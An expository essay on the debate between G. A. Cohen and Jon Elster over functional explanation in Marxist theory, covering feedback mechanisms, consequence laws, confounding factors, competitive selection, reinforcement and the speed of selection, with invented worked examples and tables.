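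The economist William Fellner tried to save the explanation by supposing that firms expect wages to go on rising. But if every firm mechanises, the demand for labour falls and wages stop rising, so a firm that believes the others will mechanise has no reason to pay for a special search for labour-saving machines. If it believes the others will not, it should search. Each firm does better by doing the opposite of what it expects the others to do, so we cannot predict what firms will do from their rationality alone.

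Elster therefore turns to causes that don't depend on anyone's interest in saving labour as such. Paul David, an economic historian, suggested that firms improve whatever techniques they are using, with no bias towards saving labour, but that improvement is quicker where production uses a lot of machinery. High wages push firms towards those techniques, and the faster progress there then reduces the need for labour. Or managers may simply notice whichever cost has risen most recently, which may be wages. In both cases capitalists as a class gain from lower wages, but that gain doesn't explain why innovation saves labour.

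Marx's argument about cheaper goods has the same structure. Elster (2023), in *What's the Alternative?*, considers a shirt maker who improves his methods in order to undersell his rivals. Shirts become cheaper, so workers can live on less, and employers in every trade can pay them less. Marx treated this saving as the aim of capitalist production. But the shirt maker aims only to sell more shirts, and his own workers buy too few of them for the saving to matter to him.

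### The state that always serves capital

Until about 1850 Marx regarded the state as the direct instrument of the capitalist class, protecting the class against the workers and against the short-sighted greed of its own members. In the 1850s he admitted that governments in France and England often acted independently, but he explained this independence by its benefits too. The French bourgeoisie, he argued, gave up political power to keep its economic power.

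Elster thinks Marx's evidence shows that the state could act independently of the capitalists, within limits. By Marx's account, aristocratic landowners ran the English government. The capitalists preferred not to take it over, because the workers would then have faced capital and government as a single enemy, and conflict would have grown sharper. The landowners could therefore pursue their own aims as long as they kept business prosperous enough to tax and did not provoke the capitalists into seizing power. Elster argues that this does not make the state capitalist, any more than keeping alive a goose that lays golden eggs makes the goose the farmer's master.

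As one of the students in Williams's notes summarizes Elster's broader argument in the 1982 article, a Marxist can explain a state action by the interest of individual capitalists in profit, by the interest of the class, which may require restraining individuals, or by the interest of capital itself, which may require the state to keep its distance from the class in order to look legitimate. A cut in taxes on profits fits the first interest. A law limiting the working day fits the second, because it keeps employers from wearing out the workforce they all need. A law that every employer hates fits the third. Because no law would count against the theory, Elster concludes that it has lost its scientific interest.

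A flexible timescale makes it even easier to find a benefit. A policy that hurts employers this year may help them in twenty, and a defeat for the workers may prepare a later victory. Elster argues that a feedback loop cannot work this way, because it responds to effects that have already occurred. A policy that starts by harming the people who sustain it should therefore disappear before its benefits arrive. Only an agent who foresees the benefits can accept a loss now for their sake, so anyone who explains a policy by its distant benefits is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that someone planned it. The argument needs qualifying, because a strong institution can survive a bad decade. But a defender of such an explanation would then have to show that the loss was bearable and that the later gain kept the policy going.

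### Methodological individualism

A general view about explanation in social science, methodological individualism, lies behind all these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the German form of the term in 1908, and the doctrine goes back in substance to the sociologist Max Weber. Elster's 1985 version holds that social phenomena can in principle be explained solely in terms of individuals and their properties, goals, beliefs and actions. Mandel (1989), in *How To Make No Sense of Marx*, a hostile review, quotes Elster's three-step account, in which social scientists explain people's desires and beliefs by causes, their actions by those desires and beliefs, and large-scale outcomes by the way many actions combine.

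Elster now calls methodological individualism an instruction to researchers rather than a doctrine. It rules out treating "capital", "humanity" or "society" as an agent with needs of its own and the power to meet them. It does not require researchers to assume that people are selfish or rational, or to favour a small state. Elster grants that researchers often cannot follow it, because too many people took part in the events or the records are poor.

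Elster illustrates the objection with a passage in which Marx says that the medieval Church recruited the best brains in the land regardless of birth, and calls this a principal means of consolidating its rule. But something is a means only if it serves someone's end. Priests could not marry and had no legitimate heirs, so the Church had to recruit from outside, and Elster thinks that any strength it gained from the newcomers was a by-product. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who was no Marxist, made a similar slip in 1971 when he suggested that social norms might be society's reaction to market failures. Alexis de Tocqueville, by contrast, held that individuals in a democracy need religion to bear the burden of freedom, and also that their religion restrains them in ways that are good for society. In Elster's reading, only the individual need explains why Americans were religious, because only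 that need gives an American a reason to believe.

Methodological individualism is more controversial than the demand for a feedback loop, and the demand does not depend on it. Levine, Sober and Wright, in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, find it ironic that Elster wants to save Marx with a principle that Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper had promoted as an alternative to Marxism. They reject the principle's aim of reducing social facts to facts about individuals, because many different combinations of individual beliefs and actions can make up the same social fact, so no single description of individuals can replace it. But they think the search for mechanisms among individuals is worthwhile. One could agree with them and still ask Cohen for a loop, since a loop may run through firms, churches or whole states, as it ran through families in the cassava village.

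Cohen accepts much of this criticism and makes a similar complaint about Marxist accounts of the state. In his 1982 reply to Elster, he conceded that Marxists had not yet produced good accounts of how their functional explanations work, but he denied that they need such an account before they can claim that an explanation is true.

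## Can we know that a benefit explains something without knowing how?

Cohen thinks that we can. His simplest example is a child who sees someone strike a match. She knows that the match burst into flame because it was struck, although she may know nothing about friction, heat or the role of oxygen in burning. Cohen would say that she has the explanation but cannot yet elaborate it, meaning describe the process that connects the cause with its effect. He thinks a Marxist can likewise know that a benefit explains an institution before anyone has traced the steps between them.

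### Knowing that and knowing how

In the essays that Roemer reprints, Cohen says the same of functional explanations. Before Darwin, naturalists could see that animals' bodies fitted their ways of life closely, and they could reasonably conclude that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly. Lamarck then gave a wrong account of how usefulness shapes an animal and Darwin a right one, but the claim about the bones did not depend on either. Cohen also imagines someone who knows no genetics and sees one insect species after another become resistant to pesticides. She will naturally conclude that the insects develop resistance because it protects them, though she can say nothing more.

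Cohen's example of the bones is more complicated than he suggests. Many naturalists before Darwin believed they knew how birds' bones came to suit flight, because they credited a creator. Fossils show that some dinosaurs that never flew also had hollow bones, so flight probably better explains why birds kept such bones than how the bones first arose.

Cohen is more cautious with his social examples. He thinks we can tell from the pattern of growth in shoe factories that something favoured large ones because they were cheaper to run, without knowing what it was. If a country's schools keep changing in ways that suit its changing economy, he thinks it is reasonable to say that they change because this helps the economy, even when we know little about who made the decisions. He grants that we should be careful until we have a fuller story, but thinks this applies to explanations of every kind,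 since historians usually have weaker evidence than natural scientists.

In the case of Marx's theory, Cohen admits that "no one has given good answers" to the question of how a benefit explains something, and he calls the answers in his own 1978 book not very satisfactory. He could say that class struggle adjusts the relations of production to the productive forces, but he does not find that enough either, because it doesn't explain what moves the new class to act or what ensures that it wins.

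Cohen and Elster agree that some process must exist but disagree about whether we have to know what it is. So the failure to find a mechanism for Marx's theory doesn't show that the theory is false. The example of the child with the match shows only that people sometimes know a cause without knowing how it works, and we still have to ask whether Marxists are in that position.

A child can strike one match, leave another lying beside it, and see that only the struck one lights. If she does this often enough, she can rule out the warmth of the room, the time of day and anything else the two matches share. A farmer can test pesticides in much the same way, by spraying one field and not the next. Nobody can run such a trial on the bones of birds, but a naturalist can compare thousands of species that live in different ways. A historian cannot introduce wage labour into one of two similar provinces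 to see what happens, and has far fewer societies to compare. Much of what makes Cohen's examples convincing is therefore missing from the case he wants to defend.

### What a regularity can hide

A consequence law, a law that an arrangement arises wherever it would have a certain effect, is supposed to take the place of such trials. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of a chapter by Elster, lists the steps by which such a law gains support: someone proposes it, checks it against cases, looks for counterexamples and weighs these against the supporting cases. Elster's example, in his essay in Roemer's collection, is that social mobility occurs whenever it would make a society more prosperous. If historians had established this law well, he says, they could explain mobility in a particular country by its effect on prosperity, even if they knew nothing about the feedback between them.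 He now finds the argument "hard to fault" in principle.

He still sees two ways in which an explanation that rests on a law can go wrong. One is that a third factor may produce both the benefit and what the benefit seems to explain. Elster takes his example from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that subjects in classical antiquity accepted their lot because people tend to adapt their beliefs to situations they cannot change. The rulers did not have to persuade them, and could have ruled by force if necessary. But the subjects' resignation was useful to the rulers, and it appeared in exactly the societies where it was useful, the very unequal ones. In moderately unequal societies, people neither resigned themselves nor revolted.

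It follows that whenever resignation would have been useful to the rulers, the subjects were resigned. This is a consequence law, and in Veyne's story it has no exceptions. Yet its usefulness to the rulers does not explain the resignation. Severe inequality explains both why the subjects resigned themselves and why this benefited the rulers. Examining more ancient societies would not reveal that the usefulness explanation is wrong, because every one of them would fit the law.

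The other danger is that another cause may produce the effect first. If a candle lights a match just before someone strikes it, it is still true that struck matches light and that the strike would have lit this one, but the strike does not explain the flame. Elster adapts Veyne's case in the same way. He supposes, contrary to what he believes, that the rulers could persuade their subjects that the social order was just, and did so whenever the subjects began to doubt it. The law would then hold because resignation was useful to the rulers. But in some places the subjects might have resigned themselves before the rulers had done anything, and there the usefulness would not explain their resignation.

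The third factor is the more serious threat to Cohen. If it produces both wage labour and the conditions in which wage labour helps growth, he is wrong about the general pattern, which is what Marx's theory is about. If a conqueror introduces wage labour ten years before local people would have done so for the sake of growth, Cohen has the wrong explanation for that country but may still be right about the pattern.

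Elster's remedy, for causal and functional explanations alike, is to fill in the steps between what explains and what is explained, because each added step leaves less room for either mistake. He used to think that only a full causal account could improve a functional explanation, but he gives this up with another imagined case. Able people rise out of the exploited class into the ruling class, which makes the regime more prosperous. Prosperity creates more positions for them to rise into and makes the regime look legitimate, so that people want to rise by themselves instead of rebelling together. So people go on rising. Someone who knows only that mobility occurs where it would bring prosperity has a very thin explanation. It improves if he finds that mobility occurs where it would, through prosperity, create legitimacy and new positions. The explanation is still functional, because he does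 not yet know that legitimacy affects people's desires and so sustains mobility. Once he adds that step, he has an ordinary causal explanation, which is why Elster calls functional explanation second-best.

This concession helps Cohen more than the remark about principle, because it means a Marxist can make progress by finding some of the steps between the growth of output and the survival of wage labour, without having to find them all at once.

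### Forty societies

An invented example shows how a third factor could mislead a historian who was testing Cohen's claim. Suppose she has records of 40 societies that had no contact with one another. She also somehow knows, for each of them, whether production relations of a certain kind, R, would make output grow faster. Let R be wage labour in place of serfdom. It would promote growth in 20 of the societies and would not in the other 20. She finds R in 13 of the 20 societies where it would promote growth and in 7 of the 20 where it would not. This is too loose for a strict law, but it looks like good evidence for a tendency. She then sorts the societies by whether a hostile neighbour threatened them:

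| | Societies with R, where R would promote growth | Societies with R, where R would not promote growth |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 societies | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Under military threat | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| No military threat | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

Among the threatened societies, R is equally common whether or not it would promote growth, and the same is true among the unthreatened ones. The difference in the top row arises only because 15 of the 20 societies where R would promote growth faced a threat, compared with 5 of the other 20. Perhaps rulers who feared invasion freed their serfs to get soldiers and taxes, and also built roads and placed steady orders for weapons, creating conditions in which wage labour would make output grow faster. In that case the threat explains both why these societies had wage labour and why it would have helped them grow.

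Cohen could fairly say that he never took a raw comparison for a law, and that a link which vanishes in this way was never a law. But the historian had to think of sorting the societies by military threat. If she had begun with an idea of the process, for example that rulers free serfs to raise tax revenue, she would have had a reason to look at what else makes rulers need revenue. Without one, she could go on to sort by climate, religion, size and so on. Three such factors, each with two values, would divide 40 societies into eight groups of five on average, and she would then have to divide each group again by whether R would promote growth.

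The table does not settle the matter either. Suppose instead that hostile neighbours threatened just those countries where wage labour would make output grow, because they wanted the wealth for themselves, and that the rulers freed their serfs in response. The prospect of growth would then help to explain wage labour, by way of the threat, and the numbers could be the same. To choose between the two stories, the historian has to find out whether the threat came before the conditions for growth or resulted from them, which is already part of asking how the benefit could explain wage labour.

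Even the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 20 cases of R were scattered at random among the 40 societies, there would be about a one in eighteen chance that 13 or more fell in societies where R promotes growth.

### Laws or mechanisms?

Elster's standard may suit functional explanation better than Cohen's. Schwartz (1993) argues in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* that Elster's view that explanations rest on mechanisms can be used to defend functional explanation, while Cohen's view that they rest on laws cannot adequately account for it.

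The village that soaks its cassava root helps to show why this is plausible. We have traced how better health keeps the custom going, so we don't need a law to know that it does. Other villages might never discover soaking and eat poisoned root for generations. It would then be false that people soak cassava wherever soaking would do them good, but the benefit would still explain why this village keeps soaking its cassava. In Veyne's case, by contrast, the law holds and the benefit explains nothing. A consequence law therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a functional explanation.

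Schwartz successfully defends functional explanation as a type against Elster's 1982 claim that it has no place in the social sciences. His argument helps Marx less, because Marx's theory would then need the mechanism that Cohen says nobody has described well. Schwartz also answers Elster's complaint that functional explanations require strange collective agents, such as "Capital" or "Humanity". He thinks the complaint works only if methodological individualism means that social phenomena do not really exist, which is an implausible reading.

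Wood (1986), in *Historical Materialism and Functional Explanation*, accepts Elster's criticism of Marx's particular functional explanations. He objects to the further claim that such explanations are flawed in principle, and says that Elster reaches it by attacking a caricature. Elster's essay of the same year partly supports Wood. Elster says there that his main target is the naive view that pointing to a benefit is enough to explain something, and he sets the more sophisticated defences aside. But he also says that this naive view is the most prominent one in Marx and later Marxists. Since Wood does not defend Marx's own examples, he and Elster disagree less than the word "caricature" suggests.

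Other philosophers doubted Cohen's account of what a functional explanation is. Cohen replied to one critic in *Walt on historical materialism and functional explanation* (1986). *Two Qualms about Functionalist Marxism* (1990) argues that no explanation can have the structure Cohen describes, and that if any did, it would not help us understand the causal core of Marx's theory. It recommends an approach by the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman instead.

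The complaint about causes has force whether or not Cohen's structure is possible. Even if we established that shoe factories grow wherever growth would cut costs, we still would not know whether this was because managers planned it or because small firms went bankrupt. We therefore could not say what would happen if the government rescued every failing firm. Marx wanted to know how capitalism would end, and a law that did not identify what keeps capitalism going would not have helped him much with that. Cohen can rightly reply that a thin explanation is still an explanation, as it is for the child with the match, but a Marxist would want a fuller one here.

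Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, answers critics who say that a functional explanation leaves an empty black box where the mechanism should be. He suggests that a benefit may explain why a pattern is hard to upset, even if it does not explain how the pattern arose or what has kept it going. For example, villagers might share a mill out of habit and never think about the cost. If one family left to grind its own grain, it would find that its bread cost more and come back. The saving ordinarily plays no part in what anyone does, but it makes the custom robust. Pettit argues that rational-choice theorists also need such explanations to apply their theory to social life outside business, so they cannot consistently forbid functionalists to use them.

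This seems a good way to defend some functional explanations. It needs less than a full history, but it does need some idea of what would bring people back if they left. We can easily guess this for a family and a mill, but it is harder to guess what would bring a country back to wage labour if it returned to serfdom.

### How many cases does history supply?

Elster's practical objections apply even if functional explanation is sound in principle. The most important is that Marx's theory has too few instances to support a law. If we want to explain the rise of capitalist relations by their effect on the productive forces, he says, the rise of capitalism seems to be our only instance.

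Cohen could answer that his law covers production relations of every kind. But his four levels of surplus allow only three changes between types of society, and the last, to a classless society with a massive surplus, has not happened. Class societies arose independently in several parts of the world, so we have more than one case of that change. But the link between class and surplus holds partly by definition. The claim that class rule arose because it would help the productive forces grow does need evidence, and most of the evidence about it predates written records.

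Capitalism exists in many countries, but most of them did not arrive at it independently. They traded with countries that already had it, copied them or came under their rule. If a single conqueror had imposed R on six of the 13 societies in the example above, those six would be more like one case than six. Insects give better evidence because different species can become resistant independently and biologists can watch it happen many times. Cohen allows that historians may never find cases of adaptation as hard to dispute as the biological ones.

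It is also hard to decide which societies count as instances. The 40-society example assumed that the historian knew where R would promote growth. In practice she would have to estimate this for each society that did not have R, and what happened later might influence her estimate. If she concludes that a country was ready for capitalism because it became capitalist and grew rich, she has assumed the law in gathering evidence for it. Elster asks how anyone could determine when capitalist relations first became the best ones for developing the productive forces, or when they will cease to be. Cohen's theory requires only that relations be good for growth, but Elster thinks "beneficial" is so vague that almost any society could count as an instance.

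For these reasons Elster thinks looking for a mechanism is a much better strategy than looking for more instances. Cohen has less reason to resist this advice than the dispute suggests. He holds that a functional explanation without an elaboration still answers some questions and points research towards the rest, and he thinks Marxists should work on the important question of how the benefit has its effect. If the evidence were good enough, he would let a historian say that wage labour spread because it raised output, even if she did not yet know how this happened. But with so few independent cases, much of that evidence would have to come from the process itself, including who freed the serfs in a particular region, what those people expected to gain, and how the lords who kept their serfs fared afterwards.

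## What kinds of mechanism would answer the objection?

In his 1978 book, Cohen had already distinguished four ways in which a benefit might bring about the thing it explains. People may choose an arrangement because they see what it will do. Competitors that happen to have the arrangement may outlast those that do not. A single firm, church or village may change under the pressure of its surroundings without anyone planning the change. Or people may adopt an arrangement for its benefits without admitting this to themselves. Cohen does not think the list is complete, and he expects several of these processes to work together in most real cases.

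### Three histories of a shoe factory

Suppose the average shoe factory in some country doubles in size over thirty years, and bigger factories make shoes more cheaply.

Managers may have known that larger factories would bring savings and expanded for that reason. Cohen calls this a purposive elaboration, and it does not require competition. Soviet planners running a whole industry without rivals could have enlarged factories for the same reason. Where firms do compete, the benefits managers foresee may include their own firm's survival.

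In a Darwinian elaboration, nobody in the industry knows that size saves money. Some owners expand because a large factory brings prestige, others expand to ease quarrels among their managers, and some firms grow without planning to. The firms that grew can sell more cheaply, and they take customers from those that stayed small. Cohen calls the growth a matter of chance, meaning only that its causes had nothing to do with the savings.

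Cohen names the remaining route after Lamarck, who thought that an animal's organs change during its life through use, as teeth might grow sharper from chewing food that needs sharp teeth. He does not apply this to factories, but it is easy to imagine how it would work there. A shoe workshop takes on extra workers for an army order. They get in each other's way, so the master has some of them only cut soles and others only stitch. He has more money that year and keeps them on when the order is finished, though he has never worked out what a pair of shoes costs him. A lacemaker, whose trade gains nothing from size, also takes on extra workers for a busy season but lets them go afterwards. The shoe workshops can end up larger than the lace workshops without any firm failing.

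Cohen says self-deception would be a fanciful explanation of large factories, but he thinks it matters for ideology. When a Marxist says it is no accident that British trade union leaders end their careers in the House of Lords, critics accuse him of believing in a conspiracy. Cohen replies that a benefit can have its effect without a conspiracy, but also that there is more deliberate design in history than the critics allow. He cites the historian Christopher Hill on the English nobility and gentry of 1641, who doubted that they could control the state without the church. They rallied to the bishops for openly social reasons, deliberately defending a doctrine they had not invented.

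A landowner who would be ashamed to defend the church for the sake of his rents might instead be persuaded by the arguments for obedience, and never ask why the arguments against it seem so weak to him. Cohen suspects that a ruling class does best with a mixture of cynics and believers, since if too many people at the top know what the doctrine is for, those below may find out. Self-deception is the hardest of the four processes to establish, because a self-deceived man writes the same letters as a sincere one. A historian would have to show that such beliefs shifted when the believers' interests did.

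Cohen also finds traces in Marx of a process of selection among ideas, in which thinkers produce doctrines with little regard to their use and a class then takes up those that suit it. On this view, people proposed communism many times over the centuries, but it became a force only when it could help a class able to act on it. Ready-made ideas will seldom suit a class exactly, but Cohen adds that they are somewhat plastic, so a change of emphasis can turn a doctrine to a new use.

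### Competition among firms

Elster accepts the Darwinian history of the shoe factory. Van Parijs (1986) emphasizes this concession in *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado*, the Spanish translation of a reply to Elster first published in English in 1982. He agrees with Elster that an explanation in social science needs a mechanism, but he thinks there are more such mechanisms in society than Elster allows.

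We can follow every step of the process. A firm's costs limit how low its price can go, and customers choosing between two similar pairs of shoes buy the cheaper one. A firm with higher costs must either match the price and lose money or keep its price and lose customers, and in the end its creditors close it. None of these people needs to know anything about the economies of large factories.

This explains the make-up of the industry without explaining any particular firm. One factory may be large because its owner is vain, but nearly all the factories are large because the small ones could not match the large ones' prices and closed. In the same way, someone could explain why most farms in a region use wage labour without finding one farmer who hired workers to raise output.

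Cohen's claim that competition is "bound to select in favour of firms whose practice is efficient" is too strong. Competition does this only if customers are free to switch and nobody covers the losses of the firms that fall behind. The savings from efficient practice must also decide which firms survive. If bankers lend more cheaply to large firms because they trust size, large factories will take over even in a trade where size saves nothing. An observer who knew only that large firms had won might wrongly attribute their success to economies of scale.

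Van Parijs remarks that the functional explanations Elster finds least troublesome, those that rest on selection among social systems, violate Elster's own methodological individualism. This is doubtful for firms. Firms are what survive or fail, but a firm fails because particular customers and creditors act on their own beliefs and desires, so Elster could still explain the whole process in terms of individuals.

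### Learning within one unit

Competition of this kind covers only a small part of social life. Governments seldom go bankrupt and close, and a village does not usually lose its customs to a rival village. Van Parijs therefore puts more weight on reinforcement, in which one person, firm or community keeps what has worked and drops what has not. In the later chapter *Explanation by Consequences and Natural Selection*, Elster names reinforcement and selection as the two main ways the consequences of behaviour can help explain why it recurs, though he focuses mostly on selection.

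Selection requires only that some units last or multiply better than others. Reinforcement requires a standard inside the unit, which Van Parijs calls its chances of satisfaction, and someone who notices, even if only dimly and occasionally, that the practice has the effect. But reinforcement can explain a change in a single unit, which selection among firms cannot.

Reinforcement could also produce the changes of emphasis by which, according to Cohen, a doctrine comes to serve a new use. Suppose a preacher in a trading town gradually devotes more of his sermons to themes his hearers welcome, without trying to please them. The preaching can change in this way without any rival preacher losing his pulpit. But the change would support Marx only if the townspeople welcomed those themes because the themes suited their economic life. If they liked a theme because the preacher was eloquent on it,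 their response would still have shaped the sermons, but the economy would not explain the change.

In *Midwife or Toad?*, a review of the 1981 book in which Van Parijs developed this account, the anthropologist Verdon (1985) objects that the account is circular and superfluous. Van Parijs first defines functional explanations as those in which a feature persists because its consequences are good, and then finds that they work because people find the consequences satisfying. Verdon thinks this adds nothing to, for example, Émile Durkheim's claim that religious ritual strengthens the bonds between people and their group. Saying that people hold rituals because rituals maximise their chances of satisfaction raises no new question and makes Durkheim's claim no easier to test. Verdon points out that one could as easily suppose that rituals crowd people together and cause enough friction to make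 them glad to go home to their scattered settlements.

Verdon is right about the ritual, because Van Parijs gives no way to measure satisfaction apart from the fact that people keep holding the ritual. But the objection does not apply to reinforcement in general. In the shoe workshop, we can see how much money is left at the end of the year and find out whether masters let the extra hands go after a bad year. If they kept them even after bad years, reinforcement would be the wrong explanation. So we can test a reinforcement explanation where we can observe both the reward and the response to it.

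Verdon also complains that Van Parijs chose an easy case. Van Parijs had linked monogamy to equal numbers of men and women, because monogamy then leaves the fewest people frustrated. According to Verdon, no serious writer on polygyny accepts this connection. The anthropologist Jack Goody had explained marriage customs by production, political control and inheritance. Societies can also sustain polygyny if men marry later than women and widows remarry. So finding a plausible reward for a custom is not evidence that people are responding to that reward.

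#### Can a whole society learn?

For Marx's theory, the practice that people keep or drop would have to be a society's production relations. Van Parijs sketches how people might try various relations at a given level of the productive forces, notice that production does better under one of them, and settle on it until the forces have grown enough to make another one better. Most people need not be aware of the connection between the relations and production most of the time.

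A language changes because thousands of speakers each try out a pronunciation, but Van Parijs thinks production relations get far fewer trials, because we learn what they do for growth only when a whole society adopts them. If societies rarely change their relations, they have almost no chance of finding the best ones, and if they change them often, it makes little sense to say the relations have settled into a fit with the productive forces.

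His solution is to suppose that societies respond to a threshold. People keep their arrangements while life is tolerable. When it becomes bad enough, they start changing them more or less blindly, and they stop when life is tolerable again, like a sleeper who shifts about until he is comfortable without necessarily finding the best position in the bed. Even a few changes can then produce a tendency, because they come when they are most needed.

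This revises Cohen's theory in two ways. First, we can no longer expect the relations best suited to growth to prevail, only that very bad ones will not last. Second, people are unlikely to find slow growth intolerable. Over thirty years, output rises by 3 per cent if it grows at 0.1 per cent a year and by 6 per cent if it grows at 0.2 per cent. A medieval village would hardly notice the difference amid the ups and downs of its harvests. Van Parijs concludes that people abandon relations that keep producing crises, such as capitalism's recurrent overproduction and unemployment. Relations would then exist because they keep crises down, which differs from Cohen's claim, since an economy can avoid crises and still stagnate. Even this version assumes that everyone finds the same things intolerable. A lord may be content with conditions that drive his serfs to revolt, so the theory still needs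 an account of class struggle.

### Does deliberate search spoil the explanation?

In most real firms, managers look for improvements but often turn out to be wrong. Elster thinks this deliberate search rules out a functional explanation, because what somebody intended explains why the firm has its new method. Erik Olin Wright thinks the search only speeds up selection.

We can separate finding a method from keeping it. Suppose ten shoe manufacturers each reorganise their works to save money. Three succeed and seven fail, and within a few years the seven have closed. The trade now uses the methods of those three because they actually saved money. The managers' intentions cannot explain this, since all ten intended to save. If all ten had calculated correctly, competition would have had no bad methods to eliminate, and we could explain the outcome by what the managers foresaw. Wright therefore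 seems to be right wherever people search but often fail, which covers a good deal of economic history, while Elster's view fits the cases where foresight is reliable.

Deliberate search can greatly speed up improvement. Suppose each of the ten firms tries one change a year. If the changes are blind and only one in a thousand is an improvement, the trade will wait about a hundred years, on average, for its first improvement. If managers choose changes deliberately and succeed one time in twenty, it will wait two or three. Elster argues in *Ulysses and the Sirens* that biology has no equivalent, because chemicals or X-rays can make mutations more frequent but cannot favour the useful ones. He compares this to breaking a typesetter's glasses, which will produce more misprints but not ones that correct the author's mistakes.

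The two processes can also occur one after the other. Cohen imagines an industry in which competition at first leads to larger factories, until managers notice the savings and begin to expand on purpose. An explanation of the whole period would then have to switch from competition to the managers' intentions, and a historian who found letters from the later managers could easily credit them with the earlier growth too.

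### Did Darwin make talk of function unnecessary?

Cohen's defence draws on biology, but the philosopher Peter Singer doubted that biology supports it. In a December 1979 review of Cohen's book, Singer accused him of sharing a popular misconception about evolution. Cohen replied in The New York Review of Books the following February that he knew Darwin was not the first to notice that long necks help giraffes survive. His point was that Darwin, by finding the mechanism, had vindicated earlier explanations of useful features.

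Singer withdrew the charge but replaced it with a subtler one. He held that a Darwinian explanation "eliminates the need to talk of the function of long necks". It need only cite how differences in neck length affected the survival and reproduction of earlier giraffes, without mentioning the value of long necks to the species.

Cohen and his critics disagree less about the word "function" than it seems. Saying that giraffes have long necks because their longer-necked ancestors ate better and left more young already explains the necks by a benefit, which is all Cohen asks for. Once we know the full causal history, the word adds nothing to it, but it lets us compare the necks with the factories and helps us see what to look for in cases where we don't yet know the history.

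Singer's remark about the species is more damaging. Cohen had written of a feature's "value to the species", but natural selection ordinarily favours whatever helps an animal leave more young than its neighbours, which may do the species no good. Each tree in a forest gains by growing above the others, though all of them would save a great deal of wood if they stayed short. Competition among firms likewise favours what is profitable to the firm. A tannery that pours its waste into the river has lower costs than one that carts it away, so it survives, and the towns downstream are worse off. Competition would therefore explain relations that advance the productive forces only where advancing them is also profitable to the firm, and a Marxist has to show that it is.

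### Why can't blind selection take a loss now for a gain later?

Elster argues that no feedback loop can carry an institution through early losses to later benefits, and his argument depends on how selection works. He pictures natural selection as a machine that receives small random changes one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It accepts a change if the first organism to have it leaves more descendants as a result. Each accepted change affects which further changes would help. The process stops at what he calls a local maximum, where every small change still available would make things worse. The machine cannot refuse a good change in order to take a better one later, or accept a harmful change in order to reach a very good one.

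In a hypothetical trade, a workshop of 10 people makes a pair of shoes for 10 shillings. With 40 people the cost rises to 11 shillings, because the firm needs a foreman and a larger building but cannot keep a machine busy. With 200 people and machines it falls to 7. A firm that grows gradually from 10 workers towards 40 loses money and closes, so competition keeps workshops at 10 people, although larger firms could make shoes for 7 shillings. A manager who understands the figures can borrow enough to cover the losses while the firm grows to 200. Without foresight, a firm can reach that size only by luck, for instance if twenty workshops merge at once for some unrelated reason, or if a rich owner doesn't mind losing money.

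Elster grants that some evolutionary changes are larger than a single mutation, but says they are still very small compared with the switch from the horse-drawn carriage to the motor car. He quotes Schumpeter's remark that adding mail coaches, however many, will never produce a railway. A change of production relations looks more like the switch to railways than the addition of coaches. If a country that frees its serfs must first go through twenty years of unsettled titles and poor harvests, the growth that follows cannot explain the reform through blind selection. Either somebody has to foresee the growth, or the country has to be able to survive the twenty years.

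Van Parijs offers a counterexample from biology. A lapwing pretends to be injured to draw a predator away from its nest. This lowers the bird's own chance of survival now and raises that of its young later, yet natural selection has favoured it. *Ulysses and the Sirens* contains the answer. Selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and a parent that takes the right amount of risk leaves more of them, so the lapwing makes no sacrifice by that measure. The example does show that we have to know which measure a process works by before we can call something a loss. For example, a policy that costs employers money may be no loss to the government that keeps it in force.

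Reinforcement can work when the benefit takes a little longer to arrive, since people can remember a bad year and still learn from the good one after it. But they must survive long enough to see the benefit and then connect it with the practice, and Van Parijs admits that this is very unlikely when the benefit is remote.

### What a mechanism has to supply

Elster says in the same book that functional explanation can sometimes be useful in sociology, provided that the sociologist makes the case each time. From the examples above we can say what such a case would contain:

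1. **Variation.** There must have been alternatives. If every workshop in the trade had been the same size, competition could not have favoured the large ones.
2. **A path from the effect to survival or spread.** The benefit itself must help to keep the arrangement going or make others adopt it. Van Parijs gives a case where it does not. An uneven stone on a beach will usually come to rest on its one broad, flat side, because waves easily tip it off the others. The position is stable, but no benefit explains it.
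3. **Retention.** What worked must carry over to the next year or the next generation. If each new owner reorganised the factory from scratch, no saving could build up into a pattern.
4. **Speed.** The process must act before conditions change so much that something else becomes useful.
5. **Evidence against accident.** The pattern must be one that luck, or some other cause, would probably not have produced.

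Deliberate choice can meet the first three conditions in people's heads, since a manager can compare alternatives on paper and remember what he learned. The mechanism then works through his beliefs, so we need to ask whether they would have changed if the savings had not appeared.

#### How fast is fast enough?

We can work out the speed of selection if we know how strong the advantage is. Let *p* be the share of firms that are large. The odds of being large are *p*/(1 − *p*), so if 10 per cent of firms are large the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose the odds multiply by 1 + *s* in each generation, where *s* measures the advantage. To reach 90 per cent the odds have to rise from 1/9 to 9, which is 81 times as high. The number of generations *n* this takes satisfies

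(1 + *s*)ⁿ = 81, so *n* = ln 81 / ln(1 + *s*).

If 10 of 100 firms are large, no large firm ever fails, and one small firm in 21 fails each year, then *s* is 0.05 and a generation is a year. If one small firm in three fails each year instead, *s* is 0.5. A custom passed from parents to children has a generation of perhaps 25 years.

| Advantage (*s*) | Generations from 10% to 90% | With yearly generations | With 25-year generations |
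|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 90 years | about 2,250 years |
| 0.5 | 11 | 11 years | about 270 years |

These figures are for a variant that a tenth of the population already has. If only one firm in a thousand is large at the start, reaching 90 per cent takes roughly twice as long.

The table illustrates Elster's doubt that institutions can adapt as fast as their surroundings change. Suppose large factories are the better choice for thirty years, until a new machine makes small ones cheaper. With an advantage of 0.05, large factories would grow from 10 per cent of the trade to only about 32 per cent in that time, but with an advantage of 0.5 they would take over almost completely. So the same explanation could be right in a trade where small firms fail quickly and wrong in one where they survive longer.

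Van Parijs replies to Elster that societies can search faster for alternatives when people are under strain, whereas organisms in trouble do not generally produce more of the mutations they need. This is a fair reply, and copying helps too, because a small firm that copies a large one raises the share of large firms without any firm going bankrupt. But a faster search increases the number of attempts without necessarily increasing the number that succeed. It also helps only where people feel the strain, and people in a society that could have grown faster may feel none.

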